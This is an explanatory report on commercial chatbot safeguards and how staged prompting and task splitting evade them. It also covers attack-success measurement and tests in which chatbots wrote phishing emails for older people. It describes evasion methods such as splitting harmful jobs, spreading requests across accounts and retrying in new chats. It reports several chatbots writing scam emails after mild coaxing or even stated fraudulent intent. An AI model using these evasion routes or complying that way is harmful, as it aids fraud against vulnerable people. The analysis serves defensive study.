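# Safeguards in commercial chatbots and how requests made in stages get past them

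## Safeguards, staged prompting and how failures are counted

Commercial chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are programs that answer written messages in ordinary language. Companies offer them to the public or to other businesses. Each chatbot runs on a language model, which has learned from a very large body of text how to continue any text it receives. A model that can write a good cover letter can also write a good phishing email, so companies add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop people from using a chatbot for harm. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should prevent.

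In staged prompting, a user obtains a harmful text through several requests, the first of which are harmless. Often every message would look ordinary if read on its own. Some other jailbreaks depend on strange wording in a single message.

### How a chatbot writes

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it works out which tokens could plausibly come next, picks one and adds it to the text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". Because the choice among plausible tokens is partly random, the same question can get different answers, and a model may refuse a request once and answer it on a later try.

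A model's context is everything it reads before it writes the next token. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for programmers, this includes the whole conversation so far, the new message and the part of the answer already written. For some current models, the context can run to a million tokens. The model keeps nothing from one message to the next. OpenAI's *Conversation state* explains that each request is independent, so earlier messages have to be sent again with the new one. In the guide's example, a knock-knock joke, the user's "Orange" makes sense only because "knock knock" and the model's "Who's there?" are sent with it.

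Each answer becomes part of the text that the model continues at the next turn (one message from the user and the chatbot's answer to it). A model that has just written three paragraphs of a story will therefore tend to keep the same characters and tone, which is what people want from a long conversation. But it also means that by the tenth turn the user has steered most of the context, partly through the model's own answers.

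### The safeguards in the order a message meets them

The first safeguard is the usage policy, the company's published list of what its chatbot may not be used for. It supplies the definitions that the other safeguards apply, but does not itself monitor conversations. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company tests its policies with outside specialists in fields such as terrorism and child safety, who review the model's responses to difficult requests.

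The next safeguard is the input classifier. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that scores text as allowed or not allowed, and an input classifier scores what the user has sent. Developers choose how much information it receives. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, an overview from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists the user's message, the conversation history, information about the user's past activity and the model's internal calculations as possible inputs. Using more of these requires more computing and adds delay, and Anthropic's classifiers already have to handle trillions of tokens. A classifier that receives only the latest message cannot take earlier messages into account.

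The message then reaches the model, which has been through refusal training. In this training, developers show the model examples of good refusals, then reward the answers that human raters or another AI system prefer. The model reads its full context, which normally includes the current conversation but not the user's other conversations. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that models trained this way may refuse a direct request but comply when a user rephrases it, breaks it into steps or puts it in a different setting.

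An output classifier checks the model's answer. It can do this while the model is still writing and cut the text off midway. Because it checks the text that would reach the user, it can catch a harmful answer even when the request looked innocent. It cannot determine what the user will do with the text or what else the user already has.

Account enforcement is the slowest safeguard, but it has the most information to work with because it can draw on everything an account has done. Under its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic may warn users, limit their use, or suspend or end their access. To find accounts that break the rules, it summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, looking for behaviour that is "violative only in aggregate". Some of its monitoring also goes beyond individual accounts. Account enforcement requires the company to keep and examine records of what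 people write, and the Frontier Model Forum counts privacy among the unsolved problems in this area.

Stacking safeguards in this way is called defence-in-depth. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, explains that every layer has holes, but a harmful request that gets through one layer may still be stopped by the next. This helps less when the layers miss the same requests. If two layers each miss one harmful request in ten, one in a hundred gets past both when their misses are unrelated, but one in ten does when their misses are identical. Staged prompting makes shared misses more likely, because every layer that judges only the latest message will pass one that is harmless on its own.

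### Two forms of staged prompting

In one form of staged prompting, a conversation moves from harmless to harmful text, and each answer sets up the next request. The other form is task splitting, in which the user divides a harmful job into parts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) requires that the parts seem benign and that together they rebuild the original task. The user doesn't have to trick the model, because it would answer each part for anyone.

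A conversation that drifts towards harm ends in a harmful answer, which a careful reader could catch without seeing the rest of the conversation, but task splitting may not produce any such answer. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) makes a similar distinction, using the term "direct harm" only for cases in which a single message carries out the harmful intent by itself.

A surprise party is a harmless example of the difficulty. Mara is planning one for her husband Tom on Saturday. The household chatbot can read the family calendar and the shopping orders, and Mara has told it to keep the party secret. Tom asks whether Saturday evening is free, and the chatbot answers that the calendar has an entry from seven o'clock. He asks what the grocery delivery will bring, and the chatbot's answer includes thirty bread rolls. Then he asks whether his sister, who lives abroad, could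 take a phone call on Saturday, and the chatbot says she will be travelling that day. Each answer alone has many ordinary explanations, but after the third Tom knows about the party.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Tom starts with odds of 1 to 50 that a party is coming, and that each answer is five times as likely if there is a party as if there is none. If the answers are independent pieces of evidence, one answer raises the odds to 1 to 10 (a probability of about 9%), two raise them to 1 to 2 (33%), and all three raise them to 5 to 2 (about 71%). Now suppose a guard on the chatbot blocks anything that makes the party more likely than not. If it checks the answers one at a time, it calculates 9% each time and lets them all through. If it checks the three together, it calculates 71% and blocks the last one. The results differ only because the guard checks more text at once in the second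 case.

Mara could have the guard block each of the three answers individually, but then Tom could never ask about his own calendar or groceries. Letting the guard read the whole conversation works better, but only while Tom stays in one conversation. If he opens a new one for each question, the guard needs his account history. If his brother asks one of the questions from another account, neither account's history contains all three answers.

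*SoK*, a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), divides monitors in real systems the same way, into those that inspect one turn, one session or several linked sessions. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that users can get around one common design, a general language model simply instructed to act as a classifier, by splitting a request into harmless-looking steps or by spreading the steps over several accounts.

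### Attack success rate

Researchers usually measure how well safeguards hold by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that produce disallowed output. They state who or what judges the output, which can be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another model. The attacker can send only one message in a single-turn test, but in a multi-turn test can send several and adapt them to the chatbot's answers.

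What counts as one attempt is less obvious than it sounds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates generally count goals. A tester takes a list of harmful requests, tries each one up to K times, and in many studies scores a request as a success if any of the K answers got through. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

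1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p at 1%, this gives 1% for a single try and about 98% for 392 tries. The number 392 comes from an earlier study that reported an 89% success rate for one attack and 31% for a rival, but drew 392 answers per request for the first and only one for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues object that such figures cannot show which attack is more effective.

The same arithmetic applies to a finding by Bengio and colleagues that skilled attackers with ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, the success rate would be roughly 7% per attempt. The finding could equally mean that half of the attacks work at once and the other half never do. A company would want to respond quite differently to these two situations, but it can't tell them apart from a single rate.

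The problem grows in multi-turn tests because each extra turn gives the attacker another chance to succeed. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that one method may beat another simply because it has a larger search budget. This may explain part of the gap between single-message and multi-message results in Cisco's test of 15 commercial models.

How answers are judged can matter even more than the number of tries. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight kinds of attack on three small open-weight models, which anyone can download, and scored the results in three ways. The crudest judge counted an answer as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. The second was a trained classifier, and the third was a language model that used written criteria to assess how specific and convincing the answer was. In a separate experiment,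 they sent 50 harmful requests to one of the models 100 times each, using the same wording every time.

| Test by Nguyen and colleagues | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Model with written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests translated into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Unchanged requests, 100 tries each | 100% | 80% | 50% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks by the first two measures and the least successful by the third. When the researchers read one model's final answers, they found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

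The results for repeated requests are more worrying. An informal check by hand found at least one real success for about 42% of the list, close to the strictest judge's figure, so asking again worked on a good part of the list without any trick. The study is small, and Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment to measure the variation, but differences as large as 96.0% against 2.7% are clear even without precise estimates.

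Better judges are hard to find. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared a purpose-built classifier with three general chat models acting as judges. The classifier caught 97.4% of the real successes, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were false alarms. The chat models caught between 6% and 65%. On a set of answers with 100 real successes, the classifier would report about 117 successes and the weakest chat model six or seven. Averaging several judges' scores may not solve the problem, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found no clear link between averaged scores and human assessments. Many of the judges in that study did little better than guessing on the output of attacks.

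A judge's errors can also make two equally safe products look different. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which attacks on each of two systems succeed half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. For the first system, the judge detects 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes, so the reported success rate is 46%. For the second, it detects 90% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 30% of the failed ones, so the reported rate is 60%.

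Nguyen and colleagues tested small models without a company's classifiers or account checks, so the results apply to refusal training in small models and don't show how a commercial chatbot would have done. Tests of commercial models should log blocks by the provider's classifier separately from refusals by the model, as *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) does. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) found no common protocol. Organisations differ in how many attempts they allow, which judges they use and what attackers they assume. An attack success rate therefore can't be interpreted or compared with another unless it is reported with the number of attempts, the judge and the product tested.

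### False refusal

Safeguards can also fail by refusing legitimate requests, an error called false refusal. A chatbot that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would be of no use to customers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a running program. The wording resembles a violent request, and stronger refusal training makes a model more likely to refuse it for that reason. Classifiers involve the same trade-off, because lowering the threshold for blocking stops more harmful text but also more harmless text.

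A false refusal rate, like an attack success rate, is hard to interpret without knowing which requests were tested. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public collections and found that the older collections of harmless but suspicious-looking requests were close to saturated, so they did little to distinguish one model from another. Lists of harmful requests can include some that aren't clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps in one widely used set of 160. Complying would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten requests on political activities. A chatbot gets a worse safety score for answering the other nine, even though refusing them may mean turning away people with ordinary questions.

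## ChatGPT: the rules, training, filters and account checks

ChatGPT has every kind of safeguard introduced so far. OpenAI explains them in its usage policies, in a long document called the Model Spec, and in a system card (a safety report) for each new model. The newest system card, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and came out on 17 November. By then, the following measures could apply to a message sent to ChatGPT.

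| Measure | What it reads | What it decides | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model | The conversation so far, with instructions from OpenAI and the developer | How much it can safely answer | A full answer, a limited answer or a refusal |
| Topic classifier | Each conversation | Whether it touches on biology or cybersecurity | A second, slower model checks what it flags |
| Safety reasoner | The flagged answer | Whether the answer breaks OpenAI's policy | The answer goes through or stops |
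| Activation classifier | The model's internal calculations while it writes | Whether harmful text seems to be coming | The answer pauses for another check |
| Safety context | Warning signs from several conversations | Which signs to bring together | The model answers with those signs in view |
| Account checks | What the account has done | Whether the user broke the rules or poses a higher risk | Stricter refusals, or loss of access |

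### From vetting developers to filtering text

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI limited misuse mainly by controlling what developers built on its models. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) records a notice in February 2021 that nobody could build generators of tweets or Instagram posts, followed in March by detailed requirements for different kinds of application. On 9 November 2022, the company stopped asking developers to register their applications and turned to automated and manual monitoring. ChatGPT opened to the public three weeks later. Its users were not building applications that OpenAI could review, so the company had to check what they wrote.

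The main automated tool was a moderation classifier. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built it. The classifier scored text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with narrower categories for some of the worst material, such as sexual content involving minors. Each category had its own score, so a developer could be strict about one and lenient about another.

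Harmful text is rare in ordinary traffic, so people labelling a random sample would mostly read harmless messages. The team therefore used active learning. The classifier scored real traffic, and people labelled the texts it rated as likely violations and those whose classification was uncertain. The team retrained the classifier on the new labels and repeated the process. Where real examples were too scarce, they used a language model to generate artificial ones.

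None of the original categories covered fraud. A phishing email can be polite and free of threats, so a classifier limited to those categories has little to detect, even if it is given the whole conversation. OpenAI added a category for advice on wrongdoing in 2024.

During ChatGPT's first year, a lot depended on the model's own refusals. Derner and Batistič (2023) tested the filters by hand in *Beyond the Safeguards*. ChatGPT refused openly harmful requests, but they could still get malicious text and code by presenting the request differently. The paper gives examples but no rates, so it's hard to tell from it how often the filters failed.

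### The usage policies and the Model Spec

The current usage policies took effect on 20 November 2026. They forbid, among other things, using ChatGPT for fraud, scams, malicious cyber activity or weapons development. They also forbid "circumventing our safeguards", which gives OpenAI grounds to act against someone who attempts a jailbreak, even if it fails. Anyone who breaks the rules may lose access but can appeal.

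The ban on circumvention is hard to apply to task splitting, because someone who asks five questions that ChatGPT would answer for anyone hasn't clearly circumvented a safeguard. A few rules do cover what people make from harmless pieces. For example, users may not aggregate private information about individuals without authorisation. They also may not use ChatGPT's answers to train a competing model, even if they first collected the answers for another purpose. But OpenAI can rarely tell from a single message whether someone is breaking such a rule.

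The policies also ban "unsolicited safety testing", so a researcher who probes ChatGPT without permission risks losing their account. OpenAI can make exceptions for particular partners. This affects the evidence, since many of the figures for the newest models come from OpenAI or from groups it invited to test them.

The Model Spec sets out how the model should behave, while the usage policies tell people what they may do. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes the Spec as a written set of rules, values and expectations. The Spec centers on a chain of command, in which OpenAI gives each rule and instruction an authority level, and the model should follow the one with more authority when two conflict. For example, if a user asks for help making a bomb, OpenAI's safety rule outranks the request.

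OpenAI teaches the model to apply the Spec by training it on a large and varied set of examples. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of the time in tests where a user plainly tried to override instructions from OpenAI or a developer.

Staged prompting may involve no such conflict. In an example from the first edition of the Model Spec, from May 2024, the model should decline when a user asks for shoplifting tips. It should help when a shop owner asks what methods thieves use, although the two answers would contain much of the same information. OpenAI wanted the model to assume good intentions because most people who ask the second question have a good reason, though a thief can ask it too.

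### Judging the answer as well as the request

Until 2025, OpenAI's safety training mostly taught models to help as much as they could if the policy allowed a request, and to refuse outright if it didn't. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI said it had moved away from this approach because, although it works well against openly malicious requests, it is brittle when the user's intent is unclear. It is especially poorly suited to biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be safe but a detailed one dangerous.

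OpenAI calls the replacement, introduced in August 2025, safe completions. During training, the company scores the answer that the model gives instead of only checking whether the model was right to refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the reward as a product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by explaining the refusal and offering a safe alternative that serves the user's interests.

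For example, a chemistry question could come from a student or from someone planning an attack. Using invented scores, a fully detailed answer gets 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A curt refusal gets 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details gets 0.7 and 1, for a reward of 0.7, so the model learns to give this answer. A cover story should help an attacker less than it did under the old training, because even a convincing one doesn't make the dangerous details safer to print.

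Yuan and colleagues compared the two methods twice, first by testing GPT-5 against o3, an older OpenAI model trained to refuse, and then by training comparable models with each method in a controlled experiment. Both times the new method made answers safer, particularly for dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. It also made the remaining failures less severe and the answers more helpful. The controlled experiment is the better evidence because GPT-5 and o3 differ in far more than their safety training.

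This training does little to prevent task splitting. If each part of a split task is safe by itself, the safety score is close to 1 every time, and the model earns the highest reward by answering each part as well as it can. To discourage that, OpenAI would have to score the answers together.

OpenAI now measures its models by their safe completion rate, the share of cases in which neither the model's answer nor any action it takes breaks policy. OpenAI built the test conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all the safety tests. It was also less likely to refuse harmless requests or add needless warnings. Since unsafe responses and excessive caution trade off against each other, an improvement in both is better evidence of progress than an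 improvement in only one.

### Filters that run while the model writes

OpenAI runs classifiers alongside the model to catch harmful answers that training fails to prevent. The strongest classifiers focus on a few subjects. Under its Preparedness Framework, which ranks dangerous capabilities, OpenAI treated the GPT-5.6 models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). GPT-6 Astra later reached the next level, "Critical", in cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

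According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, GPT-5.6 came with a fast classifier that scans every conversation for content about biology or cybersecurity. When it finds some, a slower model trained to reason about OpenAI's policy checks whether the answer violates that policy, and blocks it if so. This saves computing because the slower model processes only a small part of the traffic.

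It also means that the slower model can't catch what the faster one misses. Suppose the fast classifier flags 95% of dangerous answers and the slower model blocks 90% of those (again, these numbers are invented). Together they stop 85.5%. Task splitting could lower the first figure, since one part of a divided job may not look like biology or cybersecurity. A romance scam falls outside both subjects, whether it is written in one message or many.

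Another set of filters, the activation classifiers, reads the numbers that the model computes internally as it writes. If the pattern suggests that harmful text is coming, the system stops sending the answer to the user while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue. This approach is appealing because the model has to compute harmful content in order to write it, even if an attacker disguises the wording of the request. Anthropic's classifiers instead read the whole exchange.

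OpenAI also searches for jailbreaks automatically. NeuralTrust reports that OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of processor time looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. Such a search could easily miss someone who splits one particular job into smaller requests, because they don't need a universal method.

OpenAI (2025) lists two simpler tools for images and other files, blocklists and hash-matching. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. Both tools work only on material that someone has already identified.

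### Account checks

Some checks happen only after the conversation is over. For cybersecurity, OpenAI lists "offline detection and threat disruption" as a third layer, behind the model's refusals and the classifiers. In August 2025 the company said that when it finds a user planning to hurt other people, it sends the conversation to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban the account. If they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI may pass the case to the police.

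Banning a user doesn't take back the answers they already have, so OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to be able to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Two people can now send the same question and get different answers because of what one of them did earlier.

When a user splits a task into questions that are harmless on their own, the account's history can still count against each question. A security consultant's ordinary work may also look like an attack, and consultants whom OpenAI flags by mistake will get more refusals, although vetted professionals can apply for wider access.

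OpenAI has also started to combine warning signs from different chats, using a system it calls safety context. In the earlier example of the surprise party, a guard with something like safety context could notice the pattern even if Tom opened a new conversation for each question, as long as he kept to one account and his questions looked suspicious enough to record. The second condition is harder to meet, because a question about bread rolls doesn't raise suspicion when he asks it, and a system that collects only suspicious signs would have nothing to carry over to the next conversation.

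The company also has to know whose account it is looking at. Since November 2026, anyone who runs a service that gives other people direct access to OpenAI's models has needed the company's approval. Without such a rule, hundreds of strangers could use the models through one reseller, and OpenAI might mistake them for a single customer.

### Checks before a new model comes out

Each new model has to be trained again to refuse requests, and sometimes the training works less well than it did for the previous model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the checks meant to catch this. Models go through three stages: research, use by employees and release to the public. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Outside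 groups also test the most capable models and their protections against misuse. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, among others, because it needed more time to meet the company's standards.

One of these outside tests found a serious fault in GPT-6.2 Astra. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio got access on 26 October and tested several versions of the model with different safeguards switched on, as described in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). An early version with the biology classifiers off rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening, which earlier models had not done in the same kind of test. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards refused throughout.

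The case is a good argument for having several layers, since the classifiers would have protected the public even when the model itself almost never refused. But while the fault lasted, that protection depended entirely on the classifiers. A tester who saw only the finished product would not have noticed the fault.

OpenAI also saw a more general decline. Citing the new system card, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the company changed both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with reporting this plainly but considers the problem only partly fixed. A good result for one model is weak evidence about its successor, even when only two months separate them.

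### Long conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on. Its statement, *Helping people when they need it most*, referred in general terms to recent cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. OpenAI published it on the day that the parents of Adam Raine sued the company. Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents alleged that the chatbot had contributed to his death. OpenAI later denied responsibility in court.

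OpenAI said that ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned their intent, but could give an answer that violated its safeguards after many messages. The company wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the exchange grows.

A person in distress who writes for weeks fills the context with their own words and the model's replies, much as a patient attacker would, but without trying to trick the model. So OpenAI has to solve this problem even if it bans every attacker.

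OpenAI then introduced parental controls and began routing some sensitive conversations to its slower reasoning models. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. In December it updated the Model Spec with principles for users aged 13 to 17. It trained GPT-6 Astra to apply stricter limits for teenagers, and ChatGPT now encourages them to take breaks during long sessions.

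OpenAI now also tests its models with simulated users, in long conversations that change depending on what the model writes. The conversations cover mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance on the chatbot. These tests check every answer the model gives, while OpenAI's standard tests check only the final one. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three subjects.

The published score is the share of the model's messages that follow the policy, which can make long conversations look safer than they are. If 99% of messages are safe and failures are independent, about 39% of conversations with 50 answers would contain at least one failure (1 − 0.99^50). Failures probably cluster in the worst conversations, so the true share would be lower, but the score doesn't show by how much. The share of conversations without any failure would be more useful to a worried parent.

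A related set of tests, using conversations about self-harm and violence, is closer to staged prompting. Typically no single message reveals the user's intent, though the whole conversation can. OpenAI ran these tests on the model alone and again with safety context, and GPT-6 Astra improved significantly on all of them.

### Which jailbreak results OpenAI publishes

For some time, the jailbreak tests that OpenAI reported in its system cards used fixed sets of prompts. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into requests that its policy forbids and had automatic graders check the answers. It left out the examples that all of its models handled safely, because they no longer showed differences between the models. The faster version of GPT-5.2 did worse than the faster version of GPT-5.1, although some of the errors were the grader's. A fixed prompt doesn't change after a refusal, so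 these tests don't measure what a persistent user could achieve.

The GPT-6 Astra card still includes a fixed test on biology, violence and cybersecurity. The prompts were written by other AI models that had been told to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, to check whether Astra could also resist unfamiliar attackers. OpenAI points out that the older models do badly on this test partly because the attackers practised on them.

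OpenAI's headline figure is that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker who tried ten prompts drawn at random from such a set would still get past Astra at least once about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915^10).

The card's multi-turn test uses automated attackers to measure how well the model handles persistence. OpenAI gives the attacker n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This standard is demanding because even a small chance of failure on each attempt adds up over many attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on earlier models even though these attackers were quite different from the ones in its training.

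The description of this test doesn't identify the judge or give the number of turns each attacker had. The attackers faced the model without the production classifiers, so the result doesn't measure how often a real ChatGPT user would succeed. OpenAI acknowledges this limit and says the classifiers make jailbreaks much more difficult. The jailbreak chapter also doesn't describe an attacker who spreads a job over several conversations, which is where the new account checks and safety context ought to help.

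OpenAI's coverage of multi-turn jailbreaks also varies between models. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from 7 October, has a separate section on them. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which introduced GPT-6.1 Terra less than three weeks later, has a section on jailbreaks but no separate one for multi-turn jailbreaks.

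## Phishing emails: what chatbots refused and what they wrote

Phishing is fraud in which the sender of a message poses as a bank, a charity or a colleague to get the reader's password or money. A convincing phishing email may contain nothing that an honest one wouldn't, so it is hard to detect with any safeguard that works by reading text.

### Honest and fraudulent emails with the same words

Ramsey's *Are AI chatbots risking a new wave of convincing scams?* describes a 2023 test in which the British consumer group Which? asked ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, for a phishing email in PayPal's name. Both refused, but both would write a polished notice telling a customer that someone had logged into their account, with sound advice on securing it. PayPal could have sent the same text. Which? ran the test in May and again in October with much the same result, although the later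 version of ChatGPT needed more prompts. In May, ChatGPT wrote the email despite a strong hint of what the user wanted. It even marked the place for the link as malicious, presumably because the refused request was still in its context.

Usually a request gives no hint that the email is for phishing. In their 2024 AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that what makes a phishing email harmful is the web page or attachment behind it, which the chatbot has no access to. They conclude that a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

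Suppose 1,000 people ask for the same login notice and one is a fraudster. A filter that reads only the notice has to treat all 1,000 alike, so it can stop the fraudster only by also refusing 999 honest people. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help, because nothing in the text distinguishes the fraudster's request from the others.

The same difficulty applies to websites. *Generating Phishing Attacks using ChatGPT* (Saha Roy, Naragam and Nilizadeh, 2023) found that ChatGPT refused an openly fraudulent request but supplied harmless-looking parts that worked together as a phishing site.

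To recognise phishing, a safeguard needs evidence from outside the email. Sometimes the user provides it by stating the purpose or by asking for a message from an organisation they are unlikely to represent. Account history can also help, since someone who writes security notices for eleven banks in one afternoon looks suspicious even if every notice seems harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor add that an investigator may also have a real attack to compare the requests with.

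Email providers have other evidence, such as the sender's address and the destination of the link. Narayanan and Kapoor consider email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses the best defence. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, are less confident in scanners, because a chatbot can word every email differently to avoid filters that look for known text. They would rather have senders prove who they are and sellers of web addresses check their customers' identities, measures that would work however well the email was written.

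Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is too strong when a user openly says the email is for a scam. A model can refuse that request without turning away honest users.

### What Reuters asked for and got

The chatbots often failed to refuse requests for phishing emails. For Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, published in September 2025, reporters tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to write phishing emails aimed at older Americans and to help plan a simulated campaign. Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard, worked with the reporters and tested some of the emails on volunteers.

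The six chatbots mostly refused plainly fraudulent requests. Grok complied with one such request, warned the reporter not to use the email in the real world, and offered a more urgent version. The refusals rarely lasted, and all six chatbots wrote deceptive emails after mild coaxing or a simple cover story, such as research or a novel. GPT-5, then new, first replied that the request was for a scam that could cause real harm, but complied when the tester said please.

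Four of the chatbots also first refused to write messages in the name of the US tax authority or large banks, then wrote them. These failures are harder to excuse than a charity appeal or a discount offer, since very few people outside the tax authority have a good reason to write its payment demands. Heiding and Lermen print an even clearer failure, in which Meta AI wrote an email after the user said the aim was to take people's money. The argument about identical wording doesn't excuse that, because the intent was explicit.

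Some of the planning help was much more ordinary. Gemini suggested good times of day to email older people, advice that anyone who runs a newsletter for pensioners might ask for. It becomes part of a fraud only when combined with the phishing email, as in task splitting.

The same request could also get different answers in different sessions. Grok refused to write an email asking older people for their life savings, but wrote one a few minutes later in a new chat. ChatGPT and Meta AI refused a similar request, supposedly for a novelist, and then granted it in new sessions, while Claude and Gemini refused it consistently. Gemini turned down one journalist who claimed to be a phishing researcher but helped another the same day. A scammer needs only one usable email, so a refusal delays them by only a few minutes if they can get the email in a new chat.

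Google told Reuters it had retrained Gemini and added safeguards, but wouldn't describe them. Anthropic said phishing violates its usage policy and that it had banned scammers it caught. OpenAI declined to comment on the results, though a spokesperson said the company uses several layers of safeguards and that its investigators cut off violators. Meta called the problem industry-wide and said it invests in protections. DeepSeek and xAI, which makes Grok, didn't respond. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI told Reuters what share of scammers it catches.

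Reuters also spoke to three people who had been forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia. They said they routinely used ChatGPT to translate, role-play and answer victims' questions convincingly. Translation is among the most innocent requests a chatbot can receive. Three people's memories can't show how common this use is, and logs recovered from criminals are better evidence of what criminals ask for.

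Reuters reported examples, not how often each chatbot refused. Heiding and Lermen measured compliance rates in a separate test. They sent 40 fixed requests to each of six models and had another model judge the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 complied least. The other four each complied at least 70% of the time with one or more of the four kinds of request.

GPT-5 may have done better in the fixed test than with the reporters because the test allowed only one message per request, while a reporter could reply to a refusal. The test counted some answers as jailbreaks even though the request had mentioned no crime. Some of those answers may have been reasonable, since Heiding and Lermen write that malicious and legitimate messages "can be identical in form".

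### How many volunteers clicked

Reporters chose the nine emails, out of several dozen, that seemed most likely to fool people, and Heiding sent them to 108 older volunteers in California. Each volunteer had agreed to take part in a study of email behaviour and received one to three of the emails. Anyone who clicked the link reached a page explaining the study. Twelve volunteers (about 11%) clicked. Gemini's emails weren't included because the group was too small to test six chatbots.

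Heiding and Lermen give the counts for each chatbot. The last column, calculated from those counts, shows the range of true click rates that fit the result reasonably well.

| Chatbot | Emails sent | Clicks | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 91 | 8 | 8.8% | 5–16% |
| Grok | 83 | 3 | 3.6% | 1–10% |
| Claude | 22 | 1 | 4.5% | 1–22% |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 | 0% | 0–9% |
| ChatGPT | 33 | 0 | 0% | 0–10% |

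The ranges overlap too much to rank the chatbots from the table. ChatGPT's zero could be luck, or the reporters may have picked a dull email. Reuters warned readers against comparing the chatbots and said the study was meant to test AI-written phishing in general.

The paper puts the total at 268 emails, one fewer than the counts add up to, which makes the click rate about 4.5% per email. Reuters set its 11%, the share of people who clicked, beside a per-email figure from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients' employees fell for 5.8% of simulated phishing emails. Most of the volunteers had more than one chance to click, and measured per email, they fell for a slightly smaller share than the employees did. The comparison doesn't show whether the chatbots wrote better or worse emails, because the two groups differ in age, setting and what they received.

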